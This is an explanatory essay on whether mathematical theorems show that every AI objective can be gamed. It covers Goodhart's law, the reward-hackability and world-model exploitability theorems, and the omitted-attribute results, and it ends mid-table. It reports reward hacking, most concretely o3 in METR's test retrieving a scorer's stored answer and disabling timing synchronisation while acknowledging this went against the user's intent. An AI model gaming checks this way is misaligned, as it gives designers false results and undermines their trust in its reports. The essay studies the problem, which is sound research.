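# Which impossibility theorems support the claim that every objective can be gamed

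## What would a proof that every objective is gameable have to show?

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score on the objective its designers gave it without achieving what they wanted. It occurs in evolutionary algorithms, game-playing programs, and language models trained partly through reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training in which a numerical reward marks success. Many people who write about it believe that patching cannot end it, because any objective has a loophole that a strong enough optimiser will find. They often add that this has been proved mathematically. Several theorems are relevant, but whether they prove the claim depends on exactly what it asserts, which its usual wordings leave unclear.

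### Where the claim comes from

The worry is much older than computers. In the Greek myth, King Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, gets his wish, and can no longer eat. The modern wording comes from economics. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the remark and notes how widely others have since reinterpreted it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with a reformulation that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern then popularized. Her 1997 sentence, quoted in *Goodhart's Law* (Parker, Parsons and Azevedo), is now the best-known version: "when a measure becomes a target, it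 ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart described a tendency and Strathern's version allows no exceptions, but neither is a theorem.

AI researchers word the claim differently, and the differences matter. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, write that experienced developers have learned to expect that "most reward functions have exploitable loopholes", which allows for exceptions. The essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) goes further and holds that nobody can, in general, write a reward function that represents what we want and admits no unintended solutions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) credits Skalse, Howe and colleagues' *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) with a proof that "for any non-trivial proxy, exploits exist". Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking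 as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, derive from five axioms that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". The claim that exploits exist concerns what an optimiser could find, whereas the equilibrium claim concerns what it will do.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case of gaming in which METR, an evaluation group, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The scoring program compared the kernel's output with a precomputed correct answer. o3's code searched the running scorer for the stored answer and returned it instead of computing its own. It also switched off the synchronisation step on which the timing depended, so the kernel appeared to run almost infinitely fast. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every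 time. o3 was not trained on METR's scores, but METR reads the behaviour as evidence of what the model had earlier learned to do for reward. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. How often systems cheat is an empirical question, separate from what the theorems prove.

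METR can call o3's kernel a cheat only because there are two objectives. The true objective is the ranking of behaviours or outcomes that the designer wants followed, and here METR wanted a kernel that computes the answer quickly. The proxy is the objective that the system optimises in its place, which here is the number that the scorer produces. The kernel did extremely well on the proxy. A proxy is gameable relative to a true objective if raising the proxy can lower the true objective or fail to raise it.

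Gaming is therefore a relation between a proxy and a true objective. No objective can be gamed relative to itself, so the claim that every objective is gameable is false if taken literally. Nor is a proxy gameable merely because it is simpler than the wishes behind it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single number can perfectly represent the ordering a particular task needs. The claim has to be about proxies that differ from the true objective, and how they differ matters.

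### Policies, rewards and returns

Most of the relevant theorems use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The definitions here follow Skalse and colleagues, and later work such as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) follows them too.

A household robot, for example, finds the house dirty again every morning and does one of five things: it stays in its dock, cleans the attic, cleans the bedroom, cleans the kitchen, or hoses down the whole house. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. This robot faces only one state, so "attic with probability 0.7, kitchen with probability 0.3" is a complete policy. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. In this example, the owner's true rewards are 0 for staying in the dock, 1 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom, 3 for the kitchen and −100 for the hose.

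A policy's return is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. If each day's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous day's, an endless run of equal daily rewards adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times one day's reward. A robot that always cleans the attic, earning 1 a day, therefore has a return of 10, and one that always cleans the kitchen, earning 3 a day, has a return of 30.

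Visit counts record how often, with the same discounting, a policy takes each action in each state. The mixed policy above has a count of 7 for the attic and 3 for the kitchen, so its return is 7 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 16. The general formula has the same shape:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here J(π) is the return of policy π, R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, F(s, a) is the visit count, and the sum runs over all states and actions. Much of the theory relies on return being linear in the visit counts, because this allows questions about behaviour to be treated as geometry. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, each reward function is a direction, and a policy's return measures how far along that direction its point lies.

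The reference policy is the policy that optimisation starts from. For a language model, it might be the pretrained model before any reinforcement learning. For the robot, we will take it to be cleaning the attic every day.

### Five strengths of the claim

Now suppose the owner cannot write down the true rewards, so the robot optimises a proxy instead. The table gives the return of each unvarying routine under the true objective and under four proxies.

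| Daily routine | True return | Proxy A | Proxy B | Proxy C | Proxy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Clean the attic (reference policy) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clean the bedroom | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Clean the kitchen | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Hose down the house | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 40 |

All four proxies are wrong in at least the weak sense that each has a *misranking*, a pair of policies that it ranks in the opposite order to the true objective. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions with such a pair hackable. Among the five routines, proxy A misorders only one pair, ranking the attic above the bedroom. An optimiser that maximises proxy A still sends the robot to the kitchen every day, which is what the owner most wants.

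Proxy B also misorders a single pair, the one at the top. The robot therefore ends up in the bedroom with a true return of 20 when 30 was available. This is a *shortfall*, a result below the best possible. The owner has still gained from the optimisation, since the attic routine was worth only 10.

Proxy C might penalise reports of dirt, and a robot that never leaves its dock never reports any. The true return drops from 10 to 0, which is *net harm*, a result worse than the reference policy. The loss is small, and the owner could recover from it by switching the robot off. *Severe harm* is a result that is unboundedly or catastrophically worse, represented here by proxy D, under which the true return falls from 10 to −1,000. Proxy D differs from the true objective in only one entry, but the error does great harm because the owner considers a flooded house so bad. If an idle robot were the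 worst possible outcome, no proxy could do severe harm, however badly designed.

The last strength is *occurrence*, which requires that real optimisers reach the bad outcome. A robot that learns by trial and error, starting from the attic, may never try the hose and so never discover that proxy D scores it at 40. It then settles on the kitchen and does well, even though the maximum of proxy D is a disaster.

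Proving a misranking does not prove a shortfall, proving a shortfall does not prove net harm, and proving net harm does not prove severe harm. The converses mostly hold. Severe harm is net harm, and net harm is a shortfall because the reference policy was available and better. A shortfall implies a misranking unless the proxy has ties. A trivial reward, which gives every policy the same return, puts no pair in the wrong order, but it also gives the optimiser no reason to choose the better policy.

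Occurrence differs from the others because it concerns the search process, and it can accompany any degree of harm. METR's kernel case did occur, and METR calls the cheating it has observed relatively benign. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise describes the exploits in the research literature as typically "benign but unintended". Evidence that optimisers often find small exploits does not show that they will find ruinous ones. A ruinous policy may also exist where no optimiser is likely to look. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because their definition counts any misordered pair of policies, including pairs in which the policy with the low proxy score is the much better one. For example, a robot trained to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead and get a low score, which counts as a misranking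 even though it seems harmless.

Published terms do not match these distinctions exactly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "reward misspecification" for a proxy that fails to preserve the true ordering and reserves "reward hacking" for optimisation that degrades the true objective. A reader who then meets "hackable" in Skalse and colleagues could easily mistake a proof of misranking for a proof of harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi classify outcomes by what happens to the goal as selection on the proxy grows ever stricter. In their "weak" case, the goal stays below its maximum, which is a shortfall. In their "strong" case, the goal falls to its minimum, which is severe harm if the minimum is low enough. In their "benign" case, the proxy and the goal stop being correlated but the goal still reaches its maximum, so a measure can stop being informative, much as in Strathern's sentence,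 without any shortfall.

### What a theorem has to fix

A theorem's claim depends as much on the strength of its conclusion as on its quantifiers, the "for every" and "there exists" that determine which cases it covers.

The claim that every objective can be gamed can be trivial or alarming, depending on whether the proxy or the true objective is fixed first. If the proxy is fixed first, the claim is easy to prove. For any proxy that does not score all policies alike, the true objective can be defined as its exact negative, so that every gain on the proxy is a loss on the true objective. This result is no cause for worry, because designers don't set out to reward the opposite of what they want. The alarming version starts with the true objective a designer actually has and covers every proxy the designer could realistically write or learn. Even this version must exclude proxies that rank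 all policies exactly as the true objective does, since they cannot misrank anything. Between these two versions are theorems about proxies that omit some feature of the true objective or whose errors follow a certain statistical pattern, and theorems that require the true objective to have a special form. These theorems don't establish whether a proxy is gameable in cases that fall outside their conditions.

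The policy set, meaning the policies that the theorem lets the optimiser choose from, can by itself determine whether a proxy is gameable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that may clean any combination of three rooms. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, while the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If each policy either cleans a room or doesn't, the two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. That changes if the robot can also choose at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, with probability one half, scores 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy now ranks these two policies in the wrong order, although neither reward function has changed.

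The outcomes a policy can bring about also depend on the environment. Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI agent circled a lagoon, knocking over targets that kept reappearing, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without having to finish the race. They think the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been elsewhere or there had been no lagoon. In that case, the same score would have been an adequate proxy for racing.

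The remaining question is how much optimisation the proof assumes. Optimisation pressure is how far the optimiser has moved from the reference policy towards the proxy's maximum. Suppose that the robot climbs proxy D step by step, from the attic to the bedroom to the kitchen to the hose. Its true return triples by the time it reaches the kitchen, and only the final step ruins the house. Skalse and colleagues point to published experiments with a similar curve, in which the true reward rises along with the proxy for a while and then collapses. Their own definition depends only on whether some improvement on the proxy could lower the true return, whatever path the optimiser takes. Majka and El-Mhamdi study the limit of extreme selection. A result about that limit may be of little use to a designer who stops early, and a result about some possible misstep does not show where the optimiser ends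 up.

The theorems people cite for the claim differ in which proxies and true objectives they cover, what policy set and how much optimisation they assume, and which of the five strengths their conclusions reach.

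## Does every imperfect reward misrank some pair of behaviours?

The claim that exploits exist for any non-trivial proxy goes back to a theorem that Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022. The theorem covers nearly every proxy that a designer might write, provided the optimiser can adjust its action probabilities by small amounts. It shows that these proxies misrank some policies, which is the weakest of the five strengths. A proxy can misrank some policies even if the policy that maximises it is exactly the one the designer wants.

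### The definition and the theorem

Two reward functions form a hackable pair, relative to a policy set, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards. Moving from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. Both inequalities are strict, so a proxy that merely ties two policies has not misranked them. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two rewards are unhackable. The definition is still in use: *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies it to language models, where the policy is the model, the situation is a prompt, and the return is the average reward of the model's responses.

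Two rewards are always unhackable if one of them is trivial or if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies identically, as when one is twice the other. Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that no other unhackable pairs exist on any policy set that contains an open set. On such a set, a non-trivial proxy that is not equivalent to a non-trivial true reward must therefore misrank at least one pair of policies.

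A policy set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all policies meets this condition, but a list of ten policies does not. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, but it holds however the environment responds to those actions.

Summaries of the theorem tend to omit its exceptions. According to the paper's own abstract, two rewards are unhackable on the set of all policies only "if one of them is constant", which leaves out equivalent rewards. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, restate the result as requiring the proxy to be a multiple of the true reward. That is closer but still too narrow, since adding the same constant to every reward, for example, also preserves the ranking of policies.

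### A pass/fail reward

Suppose a robot chooses once whether to leave a dirty kitchen alone, clean half of it, or clean all of it. The proxy is a pass/fail inspection that gives no credit for cleaning half.

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leave the kitchen alone | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Clean half of it | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Clean all of it | 2 | 1 |

The proxy ties actions 1 and 2 and correctly ranks action 3 highest, so it doesn't reverse any pair of fixed actions. But the robot may also choose at random. If it switches from always taking action 2 to taking action 1 with probability 0.6 and action 3 with probability 0.4, the proxy return rises from 0 to 0.4. The true return falls from 1 to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

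Yet an optimiser that maximises this proxy cleans the whole kitchen every time, which also maximises the true return. Getting close to the maximum is nearly as good, because the proxy return is the probability of action 3 and the true return is at least twice that probability. A proxy return of at least 1 − ε therefore guarantees a true return of at least 2(1 − ε), so a robot that scores 0.95 on the inspection earns at least 1.9 of the 2 available.

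The damage in this example comes from optimising too little. If the robot switches from "always action 2" to cleaning everything one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, its proxy return rises from 0 to 0.01 while its true return falls from 1 to 0.02. Once the proxy return reaches 0.5, the true return is at least 1, so the owner is no worse off than at the start. People usually worry about optimising too strongly, but the theorem applies to this case too.

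### Why the theorem holds

The proof is easier for non-stationary policies, which can base their actions on everything that has happened so far. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on the set of all such policies.

Some policy must then be best under both rewards, namely one with the highest J₂ among the policies that maximise J₁. Any policy with a higher J₂ would have a lower J₁, and the two would form a misranked pair. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst under both rewards.

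The agent can mix the best and worst policies by choosing one at random at the start and following it for ever, with probability λ of choosing the best. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum, so under each reward, any policy's return equals that of some mixture.

For any other policy, let α be the value of λ at which the mixture matches the policy's J₁, and β the value at which it matches the policy's J₂. If α is smaller than β, the mixture with λ halfway between α and β has a higher J₁ than the policy but a lower J₂, so the rewards misrank the pair. If α is larger than β, the halfway mixture has a lower J₁ and a higher J₂, which is also a misranking. Since the rewards are unhackable, α must equal β for every policy. Both rewards therefore order policies by the same value of λ, so their rankings are identical.

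In the pass/fail example, the policy "always action 2" is at 0.5 on the true ruler, halfway between the worst return and the best, but at 0 on the proxy's. Because these positions differ, the proxy misranks the policy against any mixture with λ strictly between 0 and 0.5. The random policy above is one such mixture, with λ = 0.4.

A stationary policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state, so it cannot base all its later actions on one coin toss at the start. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a hallway. If one initial toss decides between "always go left" and "always go right", the agent walks steadily to one end. If the two policies' action probabilities are mixed instead, the agent chooses afresh at every step and wavers back and forth. For stationary policies they use a different proof, which relies on return being linear in visit counts.

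If the policies in an open set are plotted by their visit counts, they fill at least a small ball. J₁ is constant on a flat surface through the centre of the ball, higher on one side of it and lower on the other. J₂ has such a surface too. If the two surfaces are different, they divide the ball into wedges, and in one of them J₁ is higher than at the centre and J₂ is lower. Any policy in that wedge forms a misranked pair with the policy at the centre.

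Two unhackable rewards must therefore share a surface, and their returns must rise on the same side of it, since otherwise every step off the surface would raise one return and lower the other. The rewards then agree about every pair of policies in the ball and, because returns are linear, about every other pair in the policy set. We can shrink the line between any two policies and move it into the ball without turning it. Both differences in return shrink by the same factor and keep their signs, so the rewards' agreement about the short line also holds for the original pair.

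In the kitchen example, the ball might be the set of policies close to the one that chooses each action with probability one third. Raising the probability of action 3 by 0.01 and action 1 by 0.02, while lowering that of action 2 by 0.03, increases the proxy return by 0.01 and decreases the true return by 0.01. A ball of any size around this policy contains a misranked pair, but the loss in true return shrinks as the ball does.

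### Restricting the optimiser to sensible policies

Corollary 2 in the same paper shows that the theorem still applies under the obvious ways of excluding policies that no competent optimiser would choose. A designer could consider only policies whose return is within some ε of the maximum, or only policies that take one action in each state with probability at least δ. As long as ε is above 0 and δ is below 1, both sets contain an open set, so the theorem applies to them. It also applies to the set of all policies within a given distance of a reference policy, so staying close to that policy does not remove every misranking.

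For the kitchen robot, suppose we consider only policies with a proxy return of at least 0.9. A policy that cleans everything with probability 0.9 and half the kitchen otherwise has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. A policy that cleans everything with probability 0.92 and nothing otherwise has a higher proxy return, 0.92, but a lower true return, 1.84. Both policies are near-optimal and near-deterministic, and the proxy misranks them, which loses the owner 0.06 of true return. The corollary guarantees that a misranked pair exists among the near-optimal policies, but it sets no minimum on how much true return is lost.

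### Finite sets of policies

The result changes if the optimiser can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as all deterministic ones. According to Theorem 2 of the paper, every true reward then has at least one proxy that is non-trivial, unhackable and not equivalent to it. The pass/fail inspection is such a proxy when the robot must pick one of its three actions without randomising.

The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative. This reverses every strict ranking of policies, and each ranking must become a tie before it reverses. The proof stops when the first tie appears. The reward at that point is unhackable because no ranking has reversed, but it is not equivalent to the true reward because at least one strict ranking has become a tie. In the kitchen example, lowering the reward for action 2 from 1 to 0 produces this first tie and gives the same ranking as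 the inspection. Lowering it further would rank a half-clean kitchen below a dirty one.

The proof needs a path on which the first tie does not tie every policy at once, since a reward that ties them all is trivial. Skalse and colleagues argued that such a path always exists when at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues published in May 2026, found that this condition is too weak. With only two policies, A and B, a reward can rank A above B, rank B above A, or tie them. Any partner for a reward that ranks A above B is therefore equivalent, hackable or trivial, so the partner required by the theorem does not exist. The same holds for any larger set whose visit counts all lie on one straight line, because every reward then ranks the policies in order along the line, in one direction or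 the other, or ties them all. The corrected theorem requires visit counts that do not all lie on a single line. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the correction minor because most policy sets easily meet this condition, and it does not affect Theorem 1.

Even in its corrected form, Theorem 2 offers a designer little comfort. It guarantees that some unhackable partner exists, which may differ from the true reward only in tying one pair of policies. Whether the proxy that a designer has actually written is unhackable is a separate matter, and the paper's robot that may clean any combination of three rooms shows how finely it can be balanced:

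- If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. It puts cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.
- If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable, because cleaning more rooms is always better.
- If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable. It ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

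Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that details can be left out if together they matter less than any single detail kept, but this is not always enough. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 0.9, and the proxy leaves out only the kitchen. The proxy then ranks the bedroom above the attic and kitchen together, by 1.5 to 1, although the true values are 1.5 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues concede in the paper's appendix that no simple rule seems to exist, and that a designer has to check that no two sets of rooms are ranked in the wrong order.

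Designers often want a simplification, a proxy that gives equal returns to some policies the true reward separates but keeps all of the true reward's ties. If no two policies in a finite set have the same true return, and their visit counts do not all lie on one line, a non-trivial simplification always exists. If the true reward already has ties, one may not exist. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Any reward that gives three of these policies the same return also gives the fourth that return, so it is trivial.

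Some policy sets are infinite but too thin to contain an open set, and whether an imperfect reward misranks a pair then depends on the set. Suppose the kitchen robot may take action 3 or any random mixture of actions 1 and 2. The inspection scores all the mixtures 0 and misranks nothing. If the robot may instead take action 2 or any mixture of actions 1 and 3, the misranked pair returns.

### How much a misranked pair matters

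Skalse and colleagues call their definition strict, "arguably too strict", and say that a hackable pair of rewards need not lead to hacking. They chose it to avoid assuming anything about the path an optimiser takes. Reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies and sometimes jumps suddenly to better-scoring ones, so they counted every misranked pair as a possible step. The definition is also symmetric between the proxy and the true reward, which is why the dishwashing robot that could solve climate change makes its proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues do worry about simple behaviours with a low proxy score and a high true return, because an optimiser could come across them early in training, when the good true return would lead people to trust the proxy.

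They propose two ways of softening the definition but leave both for later work. One is to ignore misranked pairs whose true returns differ by less than some threshold. The other is to weight misranked pairs by the probability that an optimiser encounters them. With this weighting, the kitchen example would count for little if the optimiser went straight to action 3.

Some of the paper's conclusions go further than its theorems, such as the claim that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, since they will hardly ever rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. But it doesn't follow that they can't be safely optimised, because the pass/fail inspection is hackable and an optimiser can maximise it without any loss. The paper's appendix contains a general recipe for proxies that are harmless at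 the optimum. Any policy becomes optimal under a reward of 0 for each action it uses and −1 for every other action, though such a proxy usually misranks other policies. The obstacle is that the designer must already know which behaviour is best, and the usual reason for optimising a reward is to find that out.

The same gap affects the paper's discussion of narrow tasks. It treats a reward for one task, such as washing dishes, as a proxy for everything the owner cares about. The two are not equivalent, so the theorem implies that they are hackable. Skalse and colleagues take this to suggest that reward functions must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. Their caution is justified because the theorem guarantees only that some pair of policies is in the wrong order, and both policies in that pair might fail to wash the dishes.

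Laidlaw and colleagues reject the definition as "clearly too restrictive". They want a definition that separates reasonable proxies from rewards that have nothing to do with the designer's aims. For instance, they would not call optimising the exact negative of the true reward reward hacking. Because mediocre results are not necessarily hacking, they also count a true return as bad only if it falls below that of a reference policy, which makes hacking a form of net harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make the similar objection that we can know two rewards are hackable without knowing whether optimising the proxy produces a beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic policy. They would first compare that policy with not deploying the agent. Even a result worse than non-deployment may be no worse than a robot knocking over a vase, so they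 add a second, much lower reference point, the value of a world whose state has no connection with what people want.

The definition can track harm more closely when the policy set is much smaller. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to a set of two policies, the reference policy and the policy that maximises the repaired proxy. On that set, ties aside, "unhackable" means that maximising the proxy does not leave the designer worse off than under the reference policy, so the result rules out net harm. It does not cover any other policy, including those that the optimiser passes through on the way. Theorem 1 covers all of these policies at once, but it guarantees only that the proxy ranks some pair of them in the wrong order.

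### When the reward is right and the world model is wrong

An agent can misrank policies even with a perfect reward. Many systems plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen after each action. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward is exactly what its owner wants, but its world model wrongly predicts that it can get out from under the sofa. In the model, a route that goes under the sofa beats one that avoids it, but in the real house the robot gets stuck. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the real environment. This is the same as the definition of a hackable pair, except that the error is in the predictions instead of the reward.

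By a parallel main theorem, a world model that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the real environment is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open set. This again includes the near-optimal and near-deterministic policies. The coin-toss proof for policies with memory also carries over unchanged.

The proof from linearity requires both returns to be linear in the same visit counts. This holds for two rewards in one environment. With two environments, the same policy has one set of visit counts in the model and another in reality, so there is no single space in which two flat surfaces could cross. Bhamidipaty and colleagues work with the action probabilities instead. At each policy, a return has a gradient, which is the direction of small adjustment that raises the return fastest. If the gradients in the model and in reality point in different directions, some small adjustment raises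 the return in the model and lowers it in reality, so the policies before and after that adjustment are misranked. If the gradients point the same way throughout an open set, the agreement extends to all policies and the two models are equivalent. This is because a return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the behaviour of such functions in a small region determines their behaviour everywhere. The same argument works for two rewards in one environment, which gives a second proof of Theorem 1.

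The gradient argument also helps with language models, which Theorem 1 does not strictly cover. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible prompt-response pairs, so the policies it can represent form a thin surface that contains no open set. But the proxy and true returns still have gradients with respect to the weights. Unless these gradients point in exactly the same direction or one of them is zero, some small change to the weights raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The two gradients are very unlikely to align exactly at every setting of the weights.

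On finite policy sets, the corrected Theorem 2 guarantees that a reward has a non-equivalent partner that misranks no pair of policies, but there is no such guarantee for world models. In the counterexample, a robot starts in the bedroom or the kitchen with equal probability and earns 1 at each step for doing the right job, which is vacuuming in the bedroom and mopping in the kitchen. Its three policies are to always do the right job, always do the wrong job, or always vacuum. Whatever the model predicts about how the robot moves between the rooms, the right job always earns the maximum, the wrong job earns nothing, and constant vacuuming falls in between. The three policies therefore rank the same under every world model, so no non-equivalent model exists. The missing guarantee is harmless here, because no error in the world model can change the ranking. It is still an open question whether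 any simple condition separates exploitable from unexploitable models on finite policy sets.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also prove a limit on how large the misrankings can be. They call a world model ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the model favours one by more than ε and reality favours the other by more than ε. Let δ be the model's worst error about a single step, meaning the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let the effective horizon be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps. No pair of policies is misranked by more than ε on both sides as long as the horizon is at most

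H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the designer tolerates misrankings of up to one step's full reward (ε = 1), the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with errors of at most 1 per cent per step is then safe for planning 11 steps ahead. Extending the horizon to 101 steps requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

The formula comes from a limit on the model's error for any one policy. Over a horizon of h steps, the return in the model differs from the return in reality by at most h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), which is exactly 1 for h = 11 and δ = 0.01. If one policy's return is higher than another's by more than ε in the model but lower by more than ε in reality, the model's error for at least one of the two must exceed ε. H is the horizon at which the largest possible error reaches ε.

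No better formula is possible without further assumptions. For example, a robot might earn 1 per step until it falls down the stairs, and nothing afterwards. In reality, the left-hand corridor carries a 1 per cent risk of a fall at each step and the right-hand one is safe, but the model reverses these risks. Over 11 steps, the true value of always going right is 11 and that of always going left is 10, and the model swaps the two values. The misranking is exactly 1, and it grows with the horizon.

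Within the safe horizon, the model's estimate of every policy's return is off by at most ε, so an agent that picks the best policy according to its model ends up at most 2ε below the best possible return. The corridor robot, for example, loses 1 out of 11 by choosing left. This guarantee is stronger than ruling out ε-exploitability, whose definition doesn't cover cases where one policy is slightly better than another in the model but much worse in reality.

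In practice, the misrankings may be much smaller than the limit. Bhamidipaty and colleagues searched random environments with three states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum return of 10, and report two exploitable pairs. One had a single-step error of 0.81 and a largest misranking of 0.66, against a limit of 8.79. The other had a smaller single-step error, 0.64, but its largest misranking was 4.35, against a limit of 8.52.

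## Does leaving something out of an objective always make the outcome worse?

A proxy that misranks some pair of policies may still do no damage. Proving damage requires further assumptions about what is wrong with the proxy. The mistake theorists have studied most is omission, where the proxy includes only some of the things the designer cares about. Omission can be ruinous or harmless, depending on how far the omitted things can deteriorate and how much the designer would mind.

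### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists reached the problem first, while studying how employers should pay workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill whatever the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In their model of a home renovation, a contractor divides attention between careful work, which nobody can measure, and finishing on time, which the owner can measure. The burden on the contractor depends only on the total attention spent, and up to a certain amount the contractor is content to work without a bonus. If the careful work drops to zero, the job is worthless to the owner.

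Suppose the owner offers a bonus for punctuality, however small. An hour of careful work takes the contractor as much effort as an hour of hurrying but earns nothing, so the contractor stops working carefully and the job is worthless. Under a fixed wage, the contractor still works the hours that are no burden and doesn't mind how the owner divides them between care and speed. The best contract of the kind studied here therefore pays a fixed wage and no bonus, and adding the bonus does net harm.

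The result holds only if the two tasks compete for the worker's attention. In the teaching case, Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that help each other. If drilling basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach, the case for rewarding test scores gets stronger, even though the scores don't measure higher-order thinking. They discuss remedies other than a fixed wage, such as restricting activities that compete for the worker's time, or giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable tasks to another.

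The fixed wage works only because the contractor will do some unrewarded work and take direction about it. An optimiser that responds only to its proxy will do neither, so a fixed reward would not work for it.

### Omitted attributes and their floors

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an optimiser of that kind. In its model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, s₁ to s_L, and the human's true utility U rises with each of them. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy is any continuous function of fewer than L attributes that rises with each attribute it includes. A robot gradually changes the world from its starting state, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy approaches its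 maximum or grows without limit.

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot cares about the cleanliness of the house, s₁, and the condition of the furniture, s₂, with today's levels counting as zero. Scrubbing wears out the furniture, so s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0. The owner's utility is

U = −exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂)

which means that further gains in either attribute matter less and less, while further losses matter more and more. Today's state, (0, 0), has a utility of −2 and happens to be the best feasible one. The proxy is s₁ alone. By the time the robot has raised s₁ to 1, s₂ has fallen to −1 and U to about −3.1. At s₁ = 3, U is about −20.1.

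Two theorems generalise the example. Theorem 1 shows that if the robot settles in a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and score higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this state may not be bad.

Theorem 2, which people cite for the danger of incomplete objectives, has two conditions. The first is compactness. For every utility level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must form a compact set, which here means one that is closed and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than u. The second is that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Given compactness, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted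 attribute, some floor is low enough that optimising the proxy eventually brings the true utility down to u or below. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

The proof of the harmful direction starts with the feasible states that have utility at least u. Compactness ensures that one of them has the highest proxy score. If the omitted attribute can fall further from that state, the robot can lower it to raise a measured attribute and get a higher score. Any feasible state with that higher score must have utility below u. In the cleaning example, every feasible state with s₁ above 1 has utility below −3.09, so a robot that pushes s₁ past 1 cannot avoid the loss by taking a different route.

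Changing either condition changes the result:

| Owner's utility | Floor on s₂ | Final state | True utility, start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| −exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂) | none | s₁ grows for ever | −2, then falls without limit |
| −exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂) | −3 | (3, −3) | −2 to −20.1 |
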